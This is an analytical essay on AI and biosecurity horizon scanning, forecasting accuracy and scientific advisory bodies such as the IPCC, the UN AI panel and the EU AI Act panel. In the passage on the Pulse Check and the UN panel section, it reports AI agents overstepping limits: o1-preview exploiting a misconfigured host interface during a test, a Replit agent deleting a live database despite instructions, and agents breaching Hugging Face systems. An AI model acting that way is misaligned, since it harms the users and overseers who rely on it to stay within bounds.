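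In AI the greater worry is self-regulation. Participants in the Athens session proposed that regulators should hold companies to their own published safety policies. This is a practical first step, since companies can hardly complain about rules they wrote, but a permanent arrangement would let them set the standard and lower it whenever a competitor did. The same participants strongly supported mandatory tests by evaluators independent of industry, which would reduce the reliance on self-regulation.

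The objection is strongest when a meeting's output replaces a public decision, and weaker when the meeting recommends a pause. Parliaments can lift a pause on mirror bacteria at any time, but nobody may be able to recall the bacteria once they have spread. Delaying an expert meeting until after a full public debate can therefore also remove a choice, especially if developers carry on in the meantime. But a pause can also do harm, since patients may wait longer for a useful drug, and the public should hear about that harm from people who do not favour the pause.

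A 1976 case in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests how experts and elected bodies can divide the work. When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local residents. After hearing scientists on both sides for months, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards, and the council wrote these into a city ordinance in early 1977. The residents could do this without training in molecular biology partly because scientists had already set out the dangers and possible precautions in a public document.

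## Checking whether the scan found the right risks

A funder that acts on a scan spends money and may stop useful research, so it has good reason to ask how often earlier scans were right. Few organisers can answer, because most publish their list and move on to the next scan without checking it. Those who do look back find it hard to judge how accurate their lists were.

### Why scans are hard to score

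Vaguely worded risks are hard to check. Nobody can disprove the claim that AI may undermine public trust, because some poll will always show that trust has fallen. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) looked back over ten annual conservation scans in *Conservation issues on the horizon* and wrote that the most successful issues were often specific. Their example was invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, which divers can check by counting the fish.

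Ratings of concern can't be checked against later events, because experts can mean different things by them. An expert who answers "very concerned" may mean that the harm is likely, that it would be terrible, or that nobody is dealing with it. Two experts who both put the chance of a harm at 20% could rate their concern at 2 and 5 without either being wrong. Probability estimates can be checked, at least over many questions, because about a fifth of the things that a well-calibrated panel calls 20% likely should happen.

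A warning can also be hard to check because it may lead people to prevent the harm. Predirections' *Scanning the horizon for emerging environmental threats and opportunities*, a newsletter article by a participant in a New Zealand scan, gives several reasons why an issue may never materialise. The scanners may have misjudged it, something unrelated may have intervened, or the scan itself may have led people to deal with it in time. If nobody has built a mirror bacterium by 2040, the warning may have worked, or building one may never have been feasible. The scorer can at least check whether anyone acted on the warning. In this case, American funders have refused to pay for such work, so the warning could have made the difference. If nobody acted and the danger still failed to appear, the scanners were probably wrong.

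Sometimes a published scan also prompts journalists and researchers to write about an issue, and the extra articles then look like proof that the issue was important.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Weather forecasters sort their warnings into hits, misses and false alarms, and the same scheme works for scans with one addition.

| | Became important by the deadline | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | Hit | False alarm, or "averted" if someone acted on the warning |
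| Not on the list | Miss | Nothing to count |

The organisers have to set the deadline and define "important" beforehand, or they will be tempted to choose a deadline and definition that make the list look better. They can then calculate the share of listed issues that became important by the deadline. It is harder to calculate the share of important developments that the scanners caught, because somebody has to make a separate list of what turned out to matter, preferably without looking at the scan.

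The conservation scans began after conservationists missed a risk. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought they could have foreseen it if they had been looking.

A group can miss an issue because nobody proposed it or because the members voted it down. A wider search would address the first problem and a better scoring procedure the second, so organisers should keep the rejected proposals to tell which problem occurred. According to Predirections, the 31 panel members in the 2024 conservation scan canvassed more than 1,700 people, submitted 96 issues and published 15. The 80 or so issues they dropped can serve as a comparison group. If a third of the published issues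 and a tenth of the dropped ones have become important by 2034, the panel sorted them well. If the two shares are equal, the panel did no better than random selection. The test would slightly favour the panel, since publication itself attracts attention to an issue.

A list of risks can be good even if two in three of the issues on it come to nothing. Suppose that missing an important issue causes ten times the loss of looking into one that comes to nothing, and that looking into the important issue early would prevent its loss. An official should then follow up every issue whose chance *p* of becoming important satisfies 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means any chance above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The threshold is higher if the follow-up is a ban on research, because a mistaken ban does much more harm than an unnecessary literature review.

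### Ten years after the first conservation scan

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and his colleagues revisited the 15 issues from their 2009 scan. They reviewed the literature on each issue, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and used a Delphi-style procedure to score how its importance had changed.

Five of the 15 issues had widespread effects, among them microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensing technology to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. The hit rate is therefore 33% if only the top group counts and 73% if the moderate ones do too. This breakdown is a better guide than Sutherland and Ockendon's blog post, where they wrote that "almost all" of the issues had increased in importance and named changes in denitrifying bacteria as one that had not.

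Fifteen issues are too few to judge a scanning method. Five hits out of 15 are consistent with a long-run hit rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. If the organisers scored ten years of scans, 150 issues in all, and a third were again hits, the range would narrow to about 26% to 41%.

The strongest evidence for the scan comes from a 2010 survey of global conservation organisations. Of those asked, 77% had not heard of microplastics as a conservation issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of using mobile phones and similar devices to collect data. The panel had therefore found issues that many of the professionals responsible for them did not know about. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2018, awareness of every issue had risen. The proportion of organisations working on an issue had risen for nine of the 15 issues and fallen for six. Nobody can say how much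 of this was due to the scan, since some issues, such as microplastics, would surely have reached the newspapers anyway.

The exercise has weaknesses that a convenor of AI roundtables could avoid. Sutherland's team evaluated its own scan, and it started from its own list, so it did not count the issues it had missed.

Counting articles is another weak way to check a scan, because it measures attention. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* covers a related exercise that collected research questions. Some questions had been the subject of few review papers in ten years, even though people still considered them highly relevant. Most of these were about freshwater ecosystems, the role of social structures and the effects of conservation projects. Someone who only counted papers would have called them false alarms. The distortion is probably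 worse in AI, where a single product launch can keep one risk in the news for months.

Few scanners in other fields have attempted a similar review.

### How forecasters did on AI

Forecasting tournaments are easier to score than roundtables, because the organisers write questions with definite answers and the participants give numbers. The largest on threats to humanity was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

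Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

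Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. An official who had concluded from the AI questions that experts are too cautious about new technology, and had adjusted every forecast towards faster progress, would have made the climate forecasts worse.

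The specialists' lead on AI is also less impressive than four wins out of four suggests. If the questions were independent, the actual results would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters' (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But all four depended on how fast AI was improving, so anyone who was right about that would have done well on all of them. Together they are closer to a single question, which would favour the specialists by a factor of only two to four.

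Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports averaging private scores in a roundtable.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A horizon scan looks for the exceptions to such rules. Someone who answered "no change" to every question would get a respectable score in a tournament but would be useless on a scanning panel. Organisers who borrow scoring methods from forecasting therefore need to include plenty of questions on which the obvious answer may be wrong.

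The tournament also compared participants' accuracy on three-year forecasts with their estimates of risk over the rest of the century, and the correlations were all close to zero. A convenor therefore cannot use participants' records of forecasting next year's benchmarks to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust, whether that estimate is for 2030, as in the Delphi study, or for 2100.

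### Two biology panels that erred in opposite directions

Newer panels have answered narrower questions about AI and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

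Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it already matched them as of April 2025. The panel was wrong by at least five years about a development that it had estimated would multiply the risk by five.

The next panel erred in the other direction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would finish all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

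| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

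The studies suggest that experts may underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and overestimate what passing it will let people do. The second error partly cancels the first. In the later survey, the median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the model's virology result was already public. This is only weak evidence, because the two surveys asked different people and defined the epidemic slightly differently, but it suggests that experts do not always change their estimates as much as their own answers to "what if" questions imply. After learning the result of the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered a follow-up lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

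An indicator that is easy to check may not measure the risk a scan identified. The prediction "AI matches virologists on a test" came true without showing whether novices had become more dangerous. The trial came closer to measuring that danger but cost far more to run.

### The Pulse Check after its 18 months

The 18 months that the UN's Pulse Check asked about ended in November 2025, so the poll is old enough to check.

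Of the 14 areas, respondents rated unintended interactions among several AI systems lowest, at about 3.0 out of 5, followed by unintended autonomous actions by AI systems at about 3.1. Harm to workers was third lowest at about 3.4, and information integrity was highest at about 4.2. On the United Nations scale, 3 means "somewhat concerned", so respondents did not dismiss even the two lowest-rated areas.

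Some relevant cases came to light during the window. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model had been given a hacking test whose target failed to start, and that the model found a misconfigured management interface on the host system and used it to get the answer another way. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database after he had told it to make no changes, and Replit's chief executive apologised. The OpenAI case occurred in a test and did no damage. Lemkin's loss was small, and he recovered the data. Clear examples of harm from AI systems interacting with one another are harder to find for those months.

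On this evidence, it was reasonable for the respondents in May 2024 to expect disinformation or military AI to get worse sooner than runaway agents.

The evidence from 2026 looks very different, but it falls outside the window. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The leaders' Call of September also followed cases of AI entering real-world systems without permission. Both sets of cases involve unintended autonomous actions, which the UN's respondents had ranked second to last. They do not show whether the lowest-ranked danger, harmful interactions among several AI systems, has also grown.

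It would be unfair to mark the respondents down for this, since the UN asked them about an 18-month period and the evidence arrived after 24 months or more. A rating of 3 is also not a forecast, because the respondents could have defended it whether there had been no incidents by November 2025 or fifty. The number of published cases depends on disclosure too, since a company that reports its agents' misbehaviour will seem to have more of it than one that doesn't. Without a comparable count for 2024, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the agents' behaviour.

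The comparison does show the danger of using the ranking for longer than intended. A ministry that had planned its 2026 research from the list would have put AI agents at the bottom. The organisers also had open answers that named agents as a likely surprise, and these have proved more accurate than the averages. The people who wrote them were already very concerned about unintended harms, so their foresight should not be exaggerated.

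The poll's respondents, most of whom expected technical progress to speed up, did better on that question. Two milestones that most forecasters had placed later, the virology result and the mathematics gold medal, arrived within the period the poll covered. The respondents' answer looks right, but it can't be strictly scored because the UN asked about the pace relative to the previous three months without saying how to measure it.

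### Making the next scan scorable

Most of these difficulties come from how organisers record issues, which they can fix cheaply. The conservation scan's total budget is £9,000 a year, according to Sutherland and Ockendon, and it often spends less. Adding a few lines for each issue would cost little more. An entry could look like this, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issue | AI agents entering computer systems without permission |
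| Indicator | National cybersecurity agencies in at least five countries publicly attribute an intrusion to an agent that nobody had told to intrude |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Chance if rules stay as they are | 60% |
| Chance if developers must test agents for this before release | 35% |
| Who decides | Two people who took no part in the scan |
| Next review | December 2027 |

The indicator needs a data source that will still exist at the deadline, and ideally one that doesn't depend on companies choosing to disclose. It also shouldn't be so narrow that the danger could occur without triggering it. Using two or three indicators for each issue, at least one of which measures harm and not just capability, gives some protection.

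Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event in the table happens under existing rules, the panel scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score about 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% about 0.84, both worse than a forecast of 50%. A single score is little evidence of a panel's accuracy, but a panel that has scored 50 issues can check whether the events it rated at 60% happened about 60% of the time.

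Asking for two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't, partly solves the problem that a successful warning can look like a false alarm. The scorer checks only the forecast whose condition came true. If governments introduce the tests and the intrusions never come, the panel is marked against its 35% and gets credit for saying that action would help. The gap between the two figures does not prove that the tests would work, though. Governments are most likely to impose rules where a danger is already growing, so a panel might honestly give a higher chance of trouble if governments act. To avoid this, organisers should ask participants to imagine the same world with and without the rule.

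Organisers also need a way to remove issues, or the list will grow every year. They can retire an issue when its indicator has been met, when its deadline has passed, or when most of the panel had heard of it before the scan. An issue that is already widely known needs a monitoring body more than a horizon scan. Organisers should publish the reason for each removal so that embarrassing entries don't disappear without explanation.

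Repeat rounds show whether experts are changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions in successive waves. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth wave repeated a question from the first, held in the summer of 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Such comparisons need the same wording and the same people. If half the panel has been replaced, the organiser can't tell whether a shift in the answers comes from changed minds or new members.

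The same panel shows how easily a survey question can be misinterpreted. The institute asked participants what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It then reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing an option is not the probability of that outcome. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but thought a quarter of the panel would call it rapid, should have answered 25% for "rapid". The institute corrected its report. Organisers can catch such mistakes by asking two or three people to explain a question in their own words before it goes out.

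### AI systems as forecasters and scanners

AI systems have become good at the part of this work that has definite answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its best professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals led the ten bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and far too small a gap to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

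In September, for the first time, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that the bots read the news much as human forecasters do, but faster and more widely, and that the best bots combine models from several companies and have them debate. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had thought that language models could not compete with the best people. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with one of the companies that build the bots.

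It is less clear how well this holds up on harder questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, another leading test of AI forecasters, tend to have short horizons and to involve data series that a statistician could extrapolate. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point is fair because clients tend to ask about new situations with little data.

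Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes further gaps in forecasting. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Scans include such questions when they call for probabilities with and without a new rule. Forecasts of AI progress are especially weak. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when a technology keeps doing things for the first time.

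Horizon scanning adds an earlier step, because somebody has to think of the question. When Alexander (2026) tried out a commercial system in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he chose the topic himself, a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. Tournament organisers likewise choose the questions for the bots. By the time they have noticed a subject, decided that it matters and worded it precisely, they have done most of a scanner's job.

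Some forecasting skill probably carries over to finding new questions, since both tasks reward wide reading and noticing what other people have overlooked. One company, FutureSearch, bets on prediction markets where its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and the Hindustan Times reported that its portfolio had grown by 6% since June. A system that finds neglected evidence about a listed question may also find neglected questions. But forecasters improve by checking their forecasts against how questions resolve, and nobody has yet given AI systems comparable feedback on which questions they should have asked.

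For now, organisers can use AI where errors are easy to spot. A system can suggest five possible indicators for a vague worry, and a person can pick one. It can also update the forecasts for 30 issues every month and flag any that change sharply. A team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars to update them once. Organisers can also let AI propose issues, as long as they record which ones it proposed.

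The conservation procedure works because 25 people look in different places, and that variety could be lost if participants all use the same few AI systems for their private searches. If all 25 ask the same model what is new, the facilitator will receive many versions of one list and may mistake the repetition for agreement. Asking participants to search by themselves before consulting any AI would preserve most of the variety.

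Organisers could also use past data to test how well AI systems scan for risks. Developers already give their forecasting bots snapshots of old data to see how different instructions would have changed a forecast. Organisers could give a system only documents from before May 2024, ask it for AI risks that few people had noticed, and compare its list with the Pulse Check's open answers. But a current model's training data covers 2025 and 2026, so its list may reflect what happened later. A fair test needs a model whose training data stops before the scan date, and such a model will be weaker than the ones organisers would use today. Alternatively, they could include an AI's proposals in the next scan without telling the panel which they are, and check them when the deadlines pass.

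## Comparing roundtables with standing scientific bodies

A convenor who promises to check a list of risks in three years needs an organisation that will still be working on the subject then. Many roundtables lack one because they are single events whose staff move on to other projects. Standing scientific bodies have members, a secretariat and a date for the next report, but they must follow rules about evidence, membership and approval that a roundtable can ignore.

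The table compares a typical roundtable with five standing scientific bodies: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International AI Safety Report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act, and the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| | Roundtable | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel | OPCW board |
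|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Whatever the convenor asks | Assess research on climate change | Synthesise research on general-purpose AI, with a focus on emerging risks | Synthesise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain | Advise the EU regulator, mainly on general-purpose AI | Advise the organisation's head on science that affects the treaty |
| Who chooses members | The convenor | An elected bureau, mostly from government nominees | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission | The Director-General, from states' nominees |
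| Admissible evidence | Anything, including unpublished knowledge | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Research, company documents, forecasts | Existing research, including preprints and company reports | Research, plus information the Commission obtains from companies | Research and members' expertise |
| Who approves the text | The convenor or chair | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The 40 members | The panel | The board |
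| Treatment of dissent | Often unrecorded | Stated confidence levels; governments can have objections recorded | Writers weigh reviewers' comments; one objection printed in 2024 | "Broad consensus", with no names | Majority votes on its own rules | Members aim for consensus |
| Time to publish | Days to years | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year, with shorter updates | Four months for the first report | Alerts at any time | Two months for an urgent request, five years for a full review |
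| Power to trigger action | None | None directly | None | None | Formal alert to the regulator | Advice goes to states that can amend the treaty's lists |

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and people usually judge newer panels against it. Its authors assess the published research on climate change and send their drafts through several rounds of review by other experts and governments. Delegates from member governments then meet the authors and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on every sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. A delegation that still objects can ask the meeting to record its view.

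A government that has approved a sentence in this way cannot easily dismiss it later, and no AI body has a comparable process. But governments can also remove material. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed several figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary on cutting emissions. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers and journalists read.

The IPCC learned the value of strict evidence rules from a mistake in its 2007 assessment, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report, not peer-reviewed research. The IPCC withdrew it in 2010 and, after a review by the world's science academies that year, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. AI panels are more exposed to this kind of error because much AI research appears as preprints or company reports, and the panels have far less time to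 check it.

An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and a cycle at its biodiversity counterpart takes three, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke adds that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A seven-year cycle that began with the OECD's AI workshop in October 2022 would end in late 2029.

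### The International AI Safety Report

Governments contribute to the International AI Safety Report but do not approve its text. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel (the United States did not), and ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, has final responsibility for it. Bengio and colleagues explain that the team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content, and that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback.

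Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then comment on the whole text. For the 2026 edition, the reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from about 30 civil society organisations. The writers decide which comments to adopt, so a developer can point out an error in the description of its own model but can't veto a sentence.

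The interim edition of May 2024 included a dissent from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the advisory panel, who thought the edition's language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever steps people took. He objected to the tone rather than to a particular finding, so the dissent was easy to include. Still, officials could see who objected and why, which most roundtable notes do not show. The 2026 edition carries a general disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the writers, the advisers or any government.

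The International AI Safety Report also allows a wider range of evidence than the IPCC does. Its 2026 edition uses new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, so structured expert judgement now informs scientific assessment as well as roundtables.

The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in the autumn between them. A year is a long gap for AI. The UN panel's July report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become roughly three to eight times longer between yearly editions.

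The report's future is less secure than its regular publication suggests. It depends on a summit mandate and on a secretariat that the UK AI Security Institute shares with Mila, a Quebec research institute. If the British government lost interest, other governments would have to find a new host.

### The UN panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General put forward 40 names, with no more than two from any one country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly's vote gives them a standing that a think tank's guests lack, but it exposes the choice of members to diplomatic disputes. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports, for instance, that Ukraine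 raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated.

Negotiating the UN panel's founding resolution was an "arduous process", according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), and governments left out the rules of procedure. IPCC member governments decide how authors handle conflicts of interest, draft reports and settle disagreements. The UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out these rules themselves while also producing reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis.

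The panel first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Bengio, who co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described the work to the Assembly at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members joined one or more of seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed an editorial team to settle urgent questions. Ressa said the writing had taken about a month and a half.

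This speed left the panel little time for outside scrutiny. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also presents wider consultation as a later step. A panel can therefore work almost as fast as a roundtable if, like most roundtables, it relies on its own participants.

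Co-chair Ressa told the Assembly that the panel, which sought agreement among 40 people, had built "toward the center" and that governments were receiving the floor of its concern, not the ceiling. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that she described a deliberately cautious approach, in which the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This makes the findings hard to dismiss as alarmist. It also makes the panel poorly suited to horizon scanning, although the UN's FAQ describes it as an early-warning system. The panel can warn that a known danger is growing, but it would probably leave out a new danger that only three members had noticed.

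The panel can also publish thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. It released the first on 21 September, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face's systems. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions were present together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The members separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents and did not predict a severe loss of control. They released the brief unedited so that world leaders would have it during their week in New York. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

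The panel does not make policy recommendations. At the United Nations press conference in July, a journalist asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that this restraint makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

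In practice, the preliminary report comes close to giving advice. It describes platforms where developers, governments and scientists can talk as critical, and a UN-based one as a "promising option". Secretary-General António Guterres was free to be more direct. According to UN News' *The science is here*, he used the launch to tell governments not to wait, five days before they met in Geneva to discuss the findings.

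### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026). They argue that the panel asks for trust without showing readers how it reached its conclusions or managed its members' interests, but they do not accuse it of having been captured. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from people who wanted it to fail.

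Their complaint about dissent is largely justified. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but the members present one "broad consensus" and note that nobody has to endorse every point. The preliminary report names seven areas where the panel cannot draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI's effect on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth. It also acknowledges that experts dispute AI's role in some election interference. These passages describe uncertainty in the research but don't show where the 40 members disagreed. Ressa told the Assembly that the most contested findings had needed the most negotiation, so the members must have had differences to report.

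The panel has also published little about its funding and its members' interests. It names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues point out that it doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or publish declarations of members' interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

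According to the UN's FAQ, which predates the critique, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the FAQ contains no commitment to publish these disclosures. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while IPCC authors submit theirs in confidence to a standing committee. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish, and they have a good case, because companies employ or fund a large share of AI researchers and readers cannot guess who has which ties. They also propose rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion, and pooled funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular report.

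The critics are less persuasive about government influence. They find it unclear whether states can filter the panel's findings as they do at the IPCC. According to the preliminary report, the panel had full discretion over the content, and the UN repeated in September that the findings need no UN review or approval. The secretariat is a more reasonable worry, because it is coordinated from the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy aims. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which is a partial safeguard.

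The critics also think the panel treats evidence inconsistently. It warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about AI's capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. Tucker and colleagues cite the doubling time for software tasks, but this is a weak example because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems but doesn't build them. Excluding developers' evidence would also leave out much of what anyone knows about the newest models. The panel could instead state who produced each result and whether anyone else has reproduced it.

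Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, a choice that matches the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel had chosen its themes for their relevance to policy, but the panel published no method for ranking them. A well-run Delphi study is more transparent on this point. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, for example, readers can see how the experts scored each risk.

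The UN's September statement did not cover the donors' conditions, the members' interests or the handling of dissent. The panel could address these in its first annual report, due in 2027.

### Advisers with a route to a decision

The bodies described so far have no formal way to prompt action on their findings. The EU's AI Act gives its scientific panel a more direct route. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the model's developer.

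An alert must give the Commission, in writing, the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An alert does not oblige the Commission to take any of these steps.

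The provisions on the panel took effect in August 2025, and the Commission invited applications for 60 places that summer. Under the Act's timetable, the panel's power to issue alerts began to apply on 2 August 2026, only four months ago, so it is too early to judge how well it works. Alerts, like horizon scans, would be most useful for dangers that fall between the regulator's routine checks.

The Act requires each expert to publish a declaration of interests, as Tucker and colleagues recommend for the UN. However, the panel is less independent of its host than the UN panel. According to the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), even after a simple majority of members has voted for the panel's rules, they take effect only if its secretariat agrees. The panel's task is also narrow. It advises one regulator about models on one market, and a developer could respond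 to a finding by keeping its model out of Europe.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board shows how scientific advice works when a treaty already exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for the board, and the OPCW's Director-General appoints its 25 members from people nominated by member states. The board reviews scientific developments before the conference held every five years to review the treaty, and it answers specific questions in between.

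One such question came after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. That spring the Director-General asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agent, and it replied in July. In November 2019, states agreed to add these agents to the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. The attack prompted this process, as the Hugging Face breach prompted the UN's first brief, but the states already had a list they could amend, a procedure for amending it and scientists whose advice they were used to receiving.

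AI has no such treaty, but a working group of the board has been studying what AI means for chemical weapons. This partly fills a gap, because the UN panel treats military chemical and biological risks as outside its mandate. An AI roundtable that identifies a chemical weapons risk could send its findings to the OPCW, where they would reach states with existing obligations.

### Whether one body can do everything

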